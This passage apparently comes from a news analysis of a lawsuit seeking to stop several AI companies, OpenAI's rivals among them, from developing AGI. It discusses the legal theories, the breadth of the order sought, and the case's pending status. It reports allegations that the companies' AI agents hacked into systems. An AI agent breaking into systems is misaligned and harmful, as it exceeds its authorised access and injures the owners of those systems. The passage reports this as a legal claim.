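Hacking is the easiest of these to challenge in court because laws already forbid it and the complaint describes particular incidents, though the companies could argue that they never intended their agents to break in. It is much harder to show that developing AGI is unlawful, because Congress has not regulated it. The plaintiffs need the theory of public nuisance for that claim, and they would have to persuade a judge to apply it largely to harm that has not yet happened.

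According to Swenson, the plaintiffs want an order that stops the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. This is far more than Musk asked for, and unlike the orders he sought, it would directly prevent the conduct that the plaintiffs consider dangerous. A judge may be reluctant to halt much of an industry under a general business statute, particularly while elected officials are debating how to regulate it. A narrower order against developing AGI would raise the same problem as the Charter, which is how to define AGI.

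The suit would also restrain four of OpenAI's main rivals, which partly addresses OpenAI's complaint that states were singling it out. It would not restrain developers in China or any American company the plaintiffs did not sue. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 13 November, none of the defendants had filed a response and no court had ruled.
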